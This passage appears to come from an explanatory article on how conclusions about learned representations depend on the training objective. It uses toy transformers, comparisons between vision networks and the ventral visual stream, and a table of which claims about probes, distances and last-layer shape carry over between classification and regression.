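Researchers use in-context linear regression to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt. A small transformer receives several pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new $x$, and is trained with squared error to predict its $y$. If two rules are equally likely given the examples, and they give answers of 1 and 5, the best prediction under squared error is 3, while the best prediction under cross-entropy over tokens gives 1 and 5 half the probability each. A finding that the transformer infers the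 rule might carry over to language models, but a finding about how its last layer represents the answer might not.

For both toy models, a clean test would change only the loss. The superposition model could be trained with softmax and cross-entropy to classify which concept is active, on inputs with one active concept, and the in-context transformer could be trained to predict binned values of $y$. Testing the claim about language models would then require training transformers on the same text at several widths $m$ and a fixed depth. If the loss still fell roughly as $1/m$, width would be the likely cause.

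### From a match with the visual cortex to an objective

Neuroscientists have also reasoned from representations back to objectives. Networks trained to categorise objects predict responses in the ventral visual stream well, and more accurate networks tend to predict them better. Many researchers took this as evidence that evolution or development optimised the stream for recognising objects. That inference holds only if networks trained on other objectives match the stream less well.

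Xie and colleagues tested that premise, and it failed. A network trained with squared error to estimate only distance had almost the same brain-alignment score as one trained on 117 categories. The correlation between alignment and performance was not specific to categories either, since alignment also rose in networks trained to estimate distance, position or rotation as they got better at their own task. Xie and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume the ventral stream is optimised for categorisation alone, though their results do not show that it is optimised for spatial tasks instead.

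The category networks did score higher than the spatial networks on one measure, how well they matched primate behaviour. But the behavioural data came from categorisation tasks, so this measure may favour networks trained to categorise.

The neural scores measure how well a network's features predict recorded responses to new images, usually through a fitted linear map. They therefore reflect what information a linear map can extract from the features more than how the features are arranged. Two networks could score equally well even if one arranges its last-layer features in a line and the other in a simplex. Much of the predictive accuracy can also come from early and middle layers, which differ least between objectives.

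A better experiment would select images for which the predicted responses from the late layers differ more between category and distance networks than between random seeds. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the stream, could then show which kind of network matches the brain better. This would only rank the objectives that the researchers tried, since an untested objective might match the recordings just as well.

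### Which claims travel best

Claims about early layers and linearly readable content depend on fewer properties that change between classification and regression, so they are safer to carry over than claims about the shape of the last layer, distances or the benefit of collapse.

| Claim | What it mainly depends on | When it can fail to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| early layers are similar | inputs and architecture | the inputs have little structure of their own, like Park's city numbers |
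| a quantity is linearly readable | the information survives in some direction | later layers have discarded it, or the task never required it |
| the last layer has a certain shape | label code, label frequencies, weight decay | any of these changes |
| two inputs are close or far apart | the relative strength of all feature directions | one direction is stretched, even if no information is lost |
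| collapse helps or harms | dimension of the targets, amount of data, the score | any of these changes |

Findings about what a probe can decode are more robust to a change of objective than findings about distances. Changing the objective can easily stretch some directions more than others, which alters distances without removing information, and a probe's weights can compensate for the stretching.

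This no longer holds once a layer discards information. The last layer of Kornblith and colleagues' squared-error network, for example, seems to have discarded the differences between car models. A claim about what information can be read from a network should therefore name the layer, and we can be more confident that it carries over when that layer is well before any collapse.

Suppose a probe can recover head pose from the middle layers of a network trained to identify people. If pose varies widely in the photographs, it is reasonable to expect the same of a network trained to estimate age from those photographs, because it also has to work across different poses. There is much less reason to expect the distances between poses to match in the two networks, or pose to remain recoverable from the last layer. Fitting the same kind of probe to the age network would test the expectation without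 retraining the network.
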